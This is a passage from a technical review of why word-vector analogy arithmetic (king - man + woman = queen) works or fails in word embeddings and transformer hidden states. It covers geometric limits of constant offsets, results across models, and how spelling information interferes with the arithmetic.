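With only the first two numbers, "king" and "queen" have identical vectors. Adding the third separates them, and q = king - man + woman is then exactly the vector for "queen", (1, 0.77, 0.45). With the fourth number added, q and "queen" no longer match, because that number is about -1.0 for q but 0.35 for "queen". q is then closer to "king" (a distance of 1.13) than to "queen" (1.39).

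Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain four observations from earlier research, three of which are visible here. The first is that the patterns with the largest eigenvalues correspond to aspects of meaning. In the model, a single attribute has an eigenvalue proportional to its strength. A product of two attributes has an eigenvalue proportional to the product of their strengths, which is smaller than the eigenvalue of either attribute alone. The second observation is that analogy accuracy rises as vectors get longer and then levels off, because each new pattern adds another attribute until none are left.

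Third, tables of logarithms give better analogies than raw tables. Logarithms turn the product of the attribute factors into a sum, so mixed patterns such as royalty × gender disappear and the parallelogram is exact for any attribute strengths. In the raw table, mixed patterns can enter the vectors before weak attributes. For example, if a third attribute had a strength of 0.5, its product with royalty would have a strength of 0.3 and would enter before gender.

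Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos found in 2020 that an analogy can still hold when every sentence containing one of its word pairs, such as king and queen, is missing from the training text. In the model, this happens because the vocabulary is large. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, and each has just one partner that differs from it only in gender. Deleting all these pairs changes 256 of the 65,536 cells in the table, or 0.4%. This changes any eigenvalue by at most on the order of the square root of 256, which is 16, while the eigenvalues of the attributes are on the order of 256. "King" still appears near other words for men, which is enough to determine its position. In the four-word vocabulary, the same deletion would change a quarter of the cells and break the parallelogram.

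Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on a table of 10,000 words from Wikipedia and lost little accuracy. In simulations, analogies also survived random noise combined with the removal of 85% of the vocabulary, as long as the vectors did not have too many dimensions. With too many, the vectors start to include patterns that are only noise, and accuracy falls.

This model is built to satisfy the ratio condition, so it does not prove that real attributes act independently. The evidence for the model is that it matches several observations with one assumption. It leaves out words with several meanings, like "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

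### Relations that rule out a constant offset

Some relations cannot form parallelograms, no matter how much text a model is trained on. The clearest arguments come from research on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts in the form (subject, relation, object). A method called TransE gives each relation a vector r and trains all the vectors so that h + r = t, where h is the subject's vector and t is the object's. This method directly optimizes for the constant offsets that word2vec produces only as a side effect.

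A constant offset cannot represent a symmetric relation. *Knowledge Graph Embedding Bi-Vector Models for Symmetric Relation* (2019) gives the example of "spouse": if h is the spouse of t, then t is the spouse of h, so the offset r must satisfy both h + r = t and t + r = h. Adding the two equations gives 2r = 0, so r is zero and the two people have the same vector. *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance* (2019) lists this problem among six limitations of methods like TransE. Similarly, for "opposite", the offset from "hot" to "cold" would have to equal the offset from "cold" to "hot", which is possible only if the two words have the same vector.

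The 55.4% accuracy on opposites in the 2013 questions is consistent with this, because those pairs always run from a plain word to its negated form, as in possible : impossible. A relation that runs in one direction can have a constant offset. The contradiction arises only when the same relation must hold in both directions.

Many-to-one relations have a similar problem. Fresno and Los Angeles are both in California, so a constant offset r would require Fresno + r = California and Los Angeles + r = California, which is only possible if the two cities have the same vector. *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (2015) derives this result and also shows that a one-to-many relation, such as state to city, would give all the objects the same vector. Transitive relations fail too. The Louvre is in Paris, Paris is in France, and the Louvre is in France, so the offset r for "is located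 in" would have to equal 2r.

These arguments rule out exact offsets, but the analogy test only requires the correct word to be the nearest one. For a many-to-one relation, the offset with the smallest average squared error takes the average of the subjects to their shared object, so each subject misses the object by its distance from that average. If a state's cities lie close together and other states are far away, most questions can still be answered correctly. This is consistent with the 74.4% accuracy for US cities and states. Going from state to city is harder, which fits the drop in accuracy that Linzen found when he reversed these questions.

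A fixed offset can't swap two points or send many points to one, but a linear relational map can, because it multiplies by a matrix as well as adding a vector. These limits on offsets don't depend on how words are written, so removing surface-form information from hidden states cannot create an exact offset for symmetric or many-to-one relations.

### Circles and curves

A constant offset r cannot represent "next month". Twelve steps from January would have to lead back to January, so 12r = 0 and all the months would share one vector. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months co-occur on Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between them. For example, March and April are about as strongly associated as September and October. They call this translation symmetry, because moving every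 month forward by the same amount leaves the table of associations unchanged.

The patterns in a table with this symmetry are waves. Numbering the months from 0 to 11, and leaving out a factor that is the same for all of them, the vector for month m is

(A cos(2πm/12), A sin(2πm/12), B cos(4πm/12), B sin(4πm/12), ...)

The first two numbers complete one cycle per year, the next two complete two, and so on. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the time between months, as it roughly does on Wikipedia, the slow waves are the largest. A is therefore greater than B, and the month vectors form a circle in their two main dimensions.

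Analogy arithmetic can fail even when a relation is completely regular. In the first two coordinates, with the months on a circle of radius 1, moving to the next month is a rotation by 30 degrees rather than a fixed offset. For January : February :: July : ?, January is at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5) and July at (-1, 0), so q = February - January + July = (-1.13, 0.5). The nearest month is June, at (-0.87, 0.5), rather than August, at (-0.87, -0.5). The step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so adding it to July moves backwards through the year.

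Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. Their vectors are also made of waves, which a linear probe can combine to read out the year, with less error the more waves it uses. This works even though "ten years later" points in different directions along the curve. Real text is not perfectly symmetric, and Wikipedia's heavy coverage of the two world wars puts kinks in the curve.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. When they deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle in vectors of 1,000 dimensions. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. As in the binary model, the structure comes from many words at once. In a model with both seasons and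 binary attributes, the circle and the parallelograms occupy separate dimensions, so they can coexist.

The team then examined Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They gave it the phrase "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and "In the year" followed by a year, and took the hidden state at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, as in the word vectors. When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place through all the layers, presumably because it is also a verb. With the longer phrase, this distortion faded over successive layers.

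The case for language models is weaker than the case for word vectors, because the proofs and the deletion experiment cover only word vectors. For Gemma, the evidence is that the shapes match, and a different cause could also produce that match. Training a transformer on text with altered co-occurrences would be a direct test.

Gemma's hidden states also contained patterns that word vectors don't have. The model splits years into separate digits, and years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar hidden states. Karkada and colleagues left the largest pattern out of their maps of US states because it reflected tokenization instead of geography. It was strongest for names with two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia.

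## How well the arithmetic works on unfiltered transformer states

The circle of months in Gemma is evidence of regular structure in hidden states, but it doesn't show how often the analogy test succeeds on them. Researchers have run the test on transformer states since 2019, with accuracies ranging from under 1% to higher than GloVe's. Much of this variation comes from how they reduced a transformer's many vectors for a word to one.

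### One vector from many sentences

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, ran sentences through BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. He kept words that appeared in at least five different contexts, so each word had several vectors in every layer. To get a single vector per word, he took their first principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. He then tested these vectors on the 2013 questions and on another set from the same year that covers only word forms, such as plurals.

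| Vectors | 2013 questions | Word-form questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 18.9% | 31.2% |
| fastText | 20.3% | 28.9% |
| BERT, layer 1 | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 18.4% | 30.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 2.0% | 2.1% |

FastText, a relative of word2vec, builds a word's vector partly from the word's letter sequences. The scores are useful for comparing the rows with each other, but not as absolute levels. GloVe's 18.9% is far below the 62.7% that Levy and Goldberg got from word2vec on the 2013 questions, so something in the setup probably lowered every score.

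BERT's first layer did better than the ordinary word vectors, while GPT-2 did much worse in every layer. Ethayarajh attributes this to how much a word's vectors change with context, because the more they differ from sentence to sentence, the less a single vector can represent them. He found that a word's vectors become less similar across sentences from lower to higher layers, and that they are least similar in GPT-2. Even the best single vector, the first principal component, accounted on average for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors, after a correction for the similarity that all vectors in a layer share.

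The training task may also contribute. BERT learns to fill in masked words, so its state at a position has to represent the word there. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word, so its upper layers increasingly hold information about that word.

In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (2020), Vulić, Ponti and colleagues tested the choices one at a time. They computed a BERT vector for each of the 100,000 most frequent English words, either from the word alone or by averaging over up to 10 or 100 sentences containing it. If BERT's tokenizer split a word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces. They scored the results on BATS, using the standard arithmetic and excluding the operands from the possible answers.

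Averaging over sentences always beat presenting the word alone, but going from 10 sentences to 100 added little. A simple model of the errors explains why the added gain was small. Suppose a word's state in one sentence is w + e, where w is the same in every sentence and e varies between sentences with mean zero. The difference between q and b* then contains four errors, one for each word in the question. If they are independent and each has variance σ², their total variance is 4σ² for single sentences and 4σ²/n for averages over n sentences. Averaging over 10 sentences therefore removes 90% of the variance, and averaging over 100 removes 99%.

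This also separates context from spelling. The letters of a word are the same in every sentence, so information about them belongs to w, and averaging leaves it in place. The gain from averaging must therefore come from reducing the effect of context. The errors that remain after 100 sentences need a different explanation. Spelling is one candidate, but so are idiosyncratic meanings and unequal offsets. (The English sentences came from proceedings of the European Parliament, so some effects of that unusual context may remain too.)

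Accuracy also depended on the layer. With averages over 100 sentences, it was 22.0% for the input embeddings, 29.3% at layers 2 and 4, 17.1% at layer 9 and 22.9% at layer 12. Averaging over several layers gave better results than any single layer, and the best combinations beat fastText. Including the vectors of the special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of its input made the results worse.

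There may be no single best layer. According to *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings* (2020), Bommasani and colleagues (2020) found that the best layer depends on how many occurrences of a word are averaged, with later layers doing better when there are many. This fits the error model, because averaging would help later layers more if they vary more with context.

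### Word forms and facts

Vulić and colleagues report a single accuracy for all of BATS, but half of the BATS relations are about word forms, and a program can solve many of those from spelling alone. Petersen and colleagues give the example try : trying :: zoop : ?, where the answer is "zooping" although "zoop" means nothing. A set of vectors could therefore reach 29.3% on BATS without correctly answering any question about meaning.

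*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) tested vectors that encode only spelling, each made of 300 numbers computed from the sequences of one, two and three letters in a word. These vectors did well on the 2013 analogy questions about word forms but scored close to zero on questions about meaning, such as Athens : Greece :: Oslo : ?. The results were similar for the lowest layer of the language models in the study, which matched or exceeded GloVe's accuracy on word forms but had very low accuracy on meaning.

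Information about spelling thus helps with the inflection half of the test, even if it interferes with the factual half. If this interference were the main problem, hidden states should do reasonably well on inflections and badly on facts.

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) report results by relation type for several recent models in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. They gave each model single words without a surrounding sentence and took the hidden state from the last layer, averaging over tokens when a word had several. The candidates were about 80,000 words, or roughly 50,000 for word2vec and 60,000 for GloVe because their vocabularies are smaller. The table gives the accuracy of the standard arithmetic with the operands excluded from the candidates. The PaLM 2 Gecko row comes from an earlier version of the study, *Word Embeddings Revisited* (Freestone and Karmaker Santu,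 2024).

| Vectors | Inflections | Derived words | Encyclopedic facts | Word meanings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 77.5% | 31.9% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| GloVe | 72.0% | 35.1% | 26.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama-2-7b | 23.0% | 27.1% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.9% | 9.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Mistral | 8.4% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| OLMo | 9.4% | 9.3% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| OpenELM 3B | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
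| OpenAI ADA-002 | 76.1% | 67.7% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| PaLM 2 Gecko | 74.3% | 60.9% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

In the 2025 paper, only ADA-002 and Gecko did better on analogies than older methods. Both are embedding models, built to turn text into vectors for comparison. The five ordinary language models scored below word2vec and GloVe on every type of relation, so the abstract's conclusion that large language models do better does not hold for them. The older vectors had an advantage because their candidate lists were smaller, but this could not explain a tenfold gap on inflections.

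The two embedding models show the pattern that interference from spelling would produce. They were about twice as accurate as GloVe on derived words and less than half as accurate on facts. The ordinary language models don't show this pattern. Llama 3 got only 7.9% of the inflections right, although spelling alone is enough to solve many of them. Something else must have gone wrong with these vectors, and it could also have lowered the scores on facts.

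With word2vec, the nearest-neighbour baseline got 39.4% of the inflections right, about half of what the arithmetic achieved. With Llama 3, the baseline did better than the arithmetic on both inflections, where it got 10.0% right, and facts, where it got 1.8% against the arithmetic's 1.1%. Adding the offset made Llama 3's answers slightly worse on average.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried replacing the offset of one pair with the average offset of many pairs, which should cancel whatever is peculiar to the example pair, including its spelling. On facts, accuracy rose from 26.2% to 43.0% for GloVe, but only from 5.5% to 8.6% for Llama-2-7b, so an unlucky example pair explains little of Llama's deficit. However, averaging doesn't remove the peculiarities of b and b*, so their spelling may still interfere.

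The classifier method LRCos did better on facts than the arithmetic, reaching 17.6% for Llama-2-7b and 10.4% for Llama 3. The states therefore contain some information about which words are, for example, capital cities, even where the offsets fail to find the right one.

### Layer, pooling and tokens

Several features of this setup could lower any language model's score. The last layer is a questionable choice because its state at a word is used to predict what comes next. GPT-2's last layer was less than half as accurate as its first on the 2013 questions. Neither BERT nor GPT-2 performed best at its last layer, and the same may be true of Llama and Mistral.

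Presenting a word alone can also leave it ambiguous, as with "May" in Gemma. A shared phrase has another advantage if it adds the same vector c to every word's state. In that case, c cancels in the offset a* - a but remains in b and b*, so q and b* both shift by c.

Averaging the states of a word's tokens, known as pooling, is more harmful in Llama than in BERT. In BERT, every token can receive information from the tokens on both sides, so each piece of a word can reflect the whole. In Llama, only the last piece can. If "patrol" is a single token and "patrolling" splits into "pat" and "rolling", the offset between them is

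(h_pat + h_rolling)/2 - h_patrol

where h is the state at each token. Half of the vector for "patrolling" thus comes from a state that the model computed before the rest of the word arrived. For "student" and "students", which may be single tokens, the offset would contain no such fragment. The two offsets can then differ even if the model represents the relation in the same way in both pairs.

This tokenization effect differs from the one the interference hypothesis describes, because the researchers introduced the fragment into the vector by averaging. Using only the last token's state removes the fragment. That state may still contain information about the word's letters or number of tokens, which would be interference in the proper sense. Restricting the test to single-token words would remove differences in tokenization and leave only the effect of the letters and other features of the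 word.

The effect of these choices is visible in the scores of Llama-2-7b, which got 5.5% on encyclopedic facts here and 47% in the test by Feucht and colleagues, who used a shared phrase and the last token. The questions and candidates also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the choice of vectors alone. But a low score for isolated words in the last layer is poor evidence about what a model's states contain elsewhere.

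### Human ratings and the states of four open models

A more recent study avoids the problem of the last layer and uses human judgement instead of the nearest-neighbour test. Its analogy problems come from Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, who collected human answers to 846 problems of the form a : a* :: b : ? in 2020. The parallelogram rule predicted the most popular answers well, but simpler rules based only on word similarity did better on the full range of answers. They concluded that the parallelogram may not be a good model of how people produce analogies.

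In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) considered another explanation, that people are not very good at producing analogies. They gave the 846 problems to six language models: GPT-5-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open models DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Each model answered every problem 40 times across four wordings, for 203,040 answers in total.

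The team then recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 analogies completed by people or by the models. They rated how similar the two relations in each analogy were on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers from five of the six models received higher average ratings than human answers, by between 0.08 points for Gemma-3-27B and 0.18 for GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-32B's ratings did not differ significantly from those of people. For enigma : puzzlement :: explosion : ?, models answered "shock", which was rated 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", was rated 5.62.

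The models' advantage came from the weaker human answers. People's answers varied more, with the most common one making up only 64% of the total, against 85% for the models. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did slightly worse.

The first test of the parallelogram rule used GloVe vectors with a vocabulary of about 2.2 million words. The rule ranked the human answer first 4.8% of the time and in the top ten 22.4% of the time, compared with 6.3% and 27.3% for the models' answers. As in the 2020 study, ranking words by their similarity to b gave a better average rank than the parallelogram rule did. But the average depends heavily on a few extreme misses. For human answers, 1% of the completions accounted for half of the parallelogram rule's mean rank. The parallelogram rule did better near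 the top of the list, where a correct prediction is useful.

Liu and colleagues also measured parallelogram alignment, the cosine between the offsets a* - a and b* - b. Model answers had the largest ratings advantage over human answers on problems where they were also better aligned. The advantage was smaller when the answer was more similar to b, so that similarity did not explain it. Rarer words also received higher ratings, but the effect of alignment remained after the team accounted for this.

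Liu and colleagues tested whether the models' good answers come from parallelograms in their hidden states. They took states from every fourth layer of the four open models, computed each analogy's alignment from these states, and measured how well it predicted the ratings. The coefficients are standardized, so 0 means no relationship.

| Source of the vectors | Coefficient for predicting ratings |
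| --- | --- |
| GloVe | 0.193 |
| Gemma-3-27B, isolated words | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B, isolated words | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, isolated words | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-235B, isolated words | 0.033 |

GloVe predicted the ratings best, even though it is far simpler than any of these models, but its relationship with the ratings was also weak. If alignment was the only predictor, it explains 3.7% of the variation in ratings for GloVe, 0.9% for Gemma and 0.1% for Qwen3-235B, based on the squared coefficients.

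Part of the reason is that the cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings can depend on which pair they see first. Participants rated angry : smile and exhausted : run at 4.76 in that order and at 2.36 in reverse. Order made a significant difference in 77 of 500 comparisons, when chance would produce about 25. How well the cosine matched human ratings in word2vec and GloVe also varied by relation. It did best for relations such as farmer : tractor and failed completely for synonyms and opposites. These limits apply to every row of the table, though, so they can't explain why the hidden states did worse than GloVe.

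Results were even weaker when the words were taken from a sentence stating the analogy, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", instead of presented alone. Unlike the shared phrase that Feucht and colleagues used, this sentence puts different text before each word. "King" comes first, while the state at "woman" can include information from all three other words. If the text before each word adds its own vector to the state, the offset from "king" to "queen" includes one difference between contexts and the offset from "man" to "woman" includes another, so the two offsets may disagree even if the words' meanings form a parallelogram. The weaker result therefore doesn't show that context in general makes the structure worse.

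Liu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence for parallelograms inside the models, but they measured only how well offsets align across all the dimensions of an unmodified state. Suppose that the part of each offset that encodes meaning is identical in two pairs and has length 1, and that the rest of each offset has length 3 and points in an unrelated direction. The cosine between the full offsets is then 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1, even though the meanings form a perfect parallelogram. The result is the same whether the rest encodes spelling, idiosyncratic meaning or anything else.

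The coefficients could also be low for reasons that don't involve hidden information. Training on next-token prediction may never produce equal offsets. The reported coefficients also combine all the sampled layers, so a layer with better structure would have had only a limited effect on them.

Transforming the vectors could help separate these explanations, and Liu and colleagues did this for GloVe. They built 123,454 analogies from word pairs that were not in their test data and used them to learn a single transformation of all GloVe vectors that brought a* - a + b closer to b*. With the transformed vectors, the parallelogram rule ranked the human answer first 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%, and the models' answers first 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3%. They did not try such a transformation, or any filter for spelling, on the hidden states, so those may contain parallelograms that other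 information obscures, or they may contain none.

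## Spelling in hidden states and how it could spoil an offset

Spelling can obscure a parallelogram of meaning only if hidden states hold information about spelling. Researchers have recovered letters, sounds and word endings from the vectors of language models, even though the models receive vocabulary entries rather than letters.

### Letters in the embedding table

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small neural networks to decide from a token's input embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Half of the tokens in each test contained the letter, so guessing would score 50%. Both halves had the same mix of token lengths, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter and a network could otherwise use length as a clue. Accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters), 75.5%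 for GPT-2 and 67.1% for BERT.

These networks have hidden layers, so their success doesn't show that each letter has its own direction. The forum post *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* describes 26 linear probes, one per letter, that also worked on GPT-J.

To find out where the information comes from, Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT, a small 12-layer model, on ordinary web text and on two altered versions of it. One version replaced each token with the same random string every time, so "she" might always become "wij". This keeps grammar and meaning but breaks their connection with spelling. In the other version, every letter changed at random each time it appeared. They trained each model twice, once with a normal tokenizer and once with every whole word as a single token.

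| Training text | Normal tokenizer | Whole words as tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Same random string for each token | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| New random letters every time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The right-hand column matters most for analogies. When every word is one token, giving each word a new string only renames the vocabulary entries, so the model should learn essentially the same vectors. Accuracy still fell to chance, so the 61.2% on ordinary text must come from links between how English words are used and how they are spelled. For example, plurals tend to end in -s, and several words that begin with sl- have to do with sliding. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points when Sato and Sasano stripped inflections such as -s and -ed from the training text, and by 3.9 points when they also stripped endings such as -ly and -tion. A network can thus infer some letters from meaning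 and grammar, even if the vector has no separate component for spelling.

The normal tokenizer adds information unrelated to meaning, which is why the model trained on random letters scored 58.2%. The tokenizer builds tokens by joining neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority. If joining b and c comes before joining c and d, "abcd" may split into "a" and "bcd", but with the opposite priority it may split into "ab" and "cd". Which tokens follow each other therefore depends on their letters, even in gibberish. With a simplified tokenizer, accuracy on random letters was 62.4%. When the team removed this pattern by swapping the tokens for random ones of the same length, accuracy fell to 50.1%.

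English spelling rules also contribute. When Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter pieces, accuracy was 80.3% for pieces inside a word and 50.1% for pieces at the start of one. Only the pieces inside a word have earlier letters that limit what they can be. Larger models may have other sources of spelling information, since web text also contains word lists and spelling advice.

### Sounds, endings and common words

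A word's sound is not strictly part of its surface form, but it is also mostly unrelated to the word's meaning. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, studied how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, represents sound. A linear probe on the input embeddings predicted the correct speech sounds for about 96% of single-token words. The same kind of probe reached 42% on random embeddings, which contain no information about sound, so the difference between the two figures is better evidence that the model's embeddings encode sound than the 96% alone.

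They also used vector arithmetic on sound to test whether the model uses these directions. They asked it for words that rhyme with, say, "leet", and in the embedding of "leet" they subtracted the probe's vector for its vowel and added the vector for the vowel in "let". As they increased the size of the change, the model tended to switch to rhymes with the new vowel.

The state at a word must still contain something about its sound at layer 12, because McLaughlin and colleagues found an attention head there that reads the state at the word to be rhymed and adds similar-sounding tokens to the state where the model writes its answer. For "plush", these included an Arabic token for "sh". In a test that measured how far each component could change the model's answer from one rhyme to another, this head scored 0.48 out of 1, and the next-highest component scored 0.19.

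In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) looked for interpretable directions without choosing a property in advance. They used independent component analysis, which searches for directions along which the values are far from a bell curve, such as values that are near zero for most tokens and large for a few. People then label each direction by examining the tokens that score highest on it.

In the input embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B Base, an open model from Alibaba, "king" and "queen" share a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also has strong components for women and the letter Q, while "king" has components for the letter K, word structure and common tokens. The offset from "king" to "queen" therefore includes a change of first letter as well as gender, and the offset from "man" to "woman" would include a different change of letter.

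Information about a word's letters can persist after the embedding layer. Liu and Han followed four uses of "bank" through GPT-2, and for one of them a "Letter B" component was still among the five strongest at layer 6. But in a random sample of 150 components from three models, the annotators classed only 11 as responding mainly to form, such as capitalisation or first letters. They classed 54 as tied mainly to particular words. These counts don't measure how much of a vector's length each type accounts for.

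### How a model assembles a word

Models themselves appear to remove some information about how a word was split into tokens, through detokenization at the word's last token. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Tokens to Words* by artificially splitting words that are normally single tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the hidden state at the last piece with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary.

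In Llama-2-7b, the closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases at layer 15. The share fell in later layers, possibly because the hidden state was shifting towards the next token. For words with typing errors, about 40% matched the correct spelling at the best layer.

Words that always need several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the state from the last token into a new prompt for repeating the word twice. The model wrote the right word in 64% of cases when the state came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the right word. The model may not have assembled those words, or may have been unable to use a state from a middle layer as input.

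Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how a model begins to combine the pieces of a split word. They measured success by comparing the hidden state at the word's last piece with the state of the same word as one token, using cosine similarity near the end of the model. In Llama-2-7b, "fo" + "lder" scored 0.94, but "fo" + "od" scored only 0.51.

They compared successful and failed splits in pairs of words that shared a piece. For example, "po" + "or" succeeds and "err" + "or" fails, although both end in the same token. Copying the output of the attention heads at one early layer from "poor" to "error" closed 53% of the gap towards "poor". When the words shared their first piece, as "folder" and "food" do, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the multilayer perceptron, the part of each layer that transforms each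 position separately, closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in a signal from the earlier piece, and the perceptron combines it with the last piece. Twelve models showed the same two steps, spread over one to ten layers depending on how the model encodes word order.

The state can also change when the same letters are split into different tokens. "Ad" + "vanced" led to nearly the same predictions as "advanced", including "technology". "Advance" + "d" led to "raft" and "iet", as if the final d were the start of "draft" or "diet".

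In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at a position and its neighbours. Accuracy for both the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

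This erasure counts against a simple version of the interference hypothesis, in which the pieces of a word remain in its state and distort the arithmetic. But the probes tested which tokens were present, not which letters, and a state could lose "Ath" and "ens" while still encoding that the word starts with A. Erasure could also create a mismatch between words. Feucht shows that Llama-2-7b splits "Athens" into two tokens. If "Greece" is a single token, its state may retain its token identity while the state for "Athens" has lost much of its own, and the offset between them would include that difference.

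### Lost meaning and hidden meaning

Misspelled words seem to show directly that spelling disturbs a model's vectors. In *Semantics or spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) replaced one letter in each of 68,000 words and compared the vectors before and after, using models such as GPT-2 and BERT. Changes such as "particles" to "partfcles" removed up to 60% of what they call a word's semantic identity. The effect was stronger for words with fewer tokens, and 100 words of context did little to reduce it. They concluded that similarity between such vectors may be an unreliable guide to similarity in meaning.

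But a changed letter also changes the tokens. GPT-2 divides "contelders" into "cont", "e", "ld" and "ers", and may fail to recognise the word. Li, Liu and Gao found in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?* that disrupted splits can prevent a model from computing a word's meaning accurately. If that happens, the vector moves because meaning is missing, whereas the interference hypothesis requires the meaning to be present but obscured by the spelling. A filter that removes spelling could help if the meaning is obscured, but it can't restore a meaning the model never computed.

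Information can also be easy to read from a vector without affecting distances much. Suppose one entry is 0.1 for every word that contains an e and 0 for every other word. A linear probe would identify the letter perfectly. For Greece : Athens :: China : ?, the entry's contribution to the gap between q and "Beijing" is

0.1 - 0.1 + 0 - 0.1 = -0.1

This adds 0.01 to the squared distance between them. If the offset from country to capital has length 1, such a small amount would rarely change the answer.

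An analogy can also fail when detokenization succeeds. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) split 500 words into pairs such as "air" + "port" and built a vector for each word from the model's states at the words of a neutral sentence that followed it. Across five models, the vector was closer to the original word's reference direction than to those of the other 499 words in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases. A vector can match the right word this way and still contain a large component that spoils an analogy, because the analogy adds up the errors of several words.

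The rhyming experiment has a similar limit. It shows that the model uses the vowel directions, but not how much of an unmodified state encodes sound, because McLaughlin and colleagues could make the change as large as they needed. Whether surface form spoils analogy arithmetic depends on how large its component is relative to the offset in meaning.

### A toy model of interference

A toy model shows how large the component has to be. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any language model. Each word's vector has three parts:

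vector = s + m + f

The shared part s is the same for every word, for instance because every word follows the same phrase. The meaning part m forms perfect parallelograms, so it changes by the same offset d, of length D, from a to a* and from b to b*. The form part f is random, independent across words and unrelated to meaning. It has mean zero and average squared length F.

In the difference between q and b*, the shared parts and the meaning parts cancel, which leaves

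q - b* = f(a*) - f(a) + f(b) - f(b*)

As with the context errors of four independent words, the average squared lengths add up, so the expected squared distance from q to b* is 4F. For the operand b, the calculation is

q - b = d + f(a*) - f(a)

This has an expected squared length of D² + 2F. The form part of b cancels because q also contains it, which gives b an advantage over b*. On average, b is closer to q when 4F exceeds D² + 2F, that is, when F > D²/2.

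| With D = 1 | F = 0.3 | F = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected squared distance from q to b* | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Expected squared distance from q to b | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Closer to q on average | b* | b |
| Approximate angle between the offsets | 51° | 67° |

The meaning parts are identical in the two columns. Only the amount of form has changed, and it has moved the angle between the full offsets past the 60-degree limit. (Ranking by cosine gives the same order as ranking by distance if the candidates have equal lengths.)

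Operand exclusion removes b from the list, and the remaining words don't have its advantage. Let c be another word whose meaning part is a distance H from that of b*. The expected squared distance from c to q is H² + 4F, so on average c is further from q than b* is, however large F is. Form that varies independently from word to word therefore mainly causes operand errors, which the usual scoring hides.

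Form can produce other errors only if it varies enough by chance or is similar in several words. Chance matters more when the form part occupies few dimensions. With F = 0.8, H = 1 and normally distributed form parts, a given wrong word beats b* about 1% of the time if the form parts are spread over 100 dimensions, and about 20% of the time if they are spread over 10. A list of 21 wrong capitals would then cause errors in at most about a fifth of the questions with 100 dimensions, but in many more with 10. The total amount of spelling information is therefore not enough to predict accuracy.

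Similar spelling has a more systematic effect. If c is spelled somewhat like b, the form parts of the two words are no longer independent. Let r be their average dot product divided by F, so that r is 0 for unrelated spellings and 1 for identical ones. The expected squared distance from q to c becomes

H² + 4F - 2rF

On average, c now beats b* if H² is less than 2rF. With F = 0.8 and r = 0.5, this happens for any word whose squared distance from b* in meaning is below 0.8. In the question about China, Chisinau, the capital of Moldova, could beat b* this way because it starts with the same three letters as "China". Being spelled like a* also brings a word closer to q, while being spelled like a moves it further away, because the arithmetic subtracts a.

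### When form helps

The calculation changes when both pairs differ in spelling in the same way. In code : coding :: dance : dancing, the words in each pair share most of their letters, and the second word adds -ing. If the form part consists of a stem and an ending, the stem cancels within each pair and the ending cancels between the pairs, so form adds nothing to the distance from q to "dancing".

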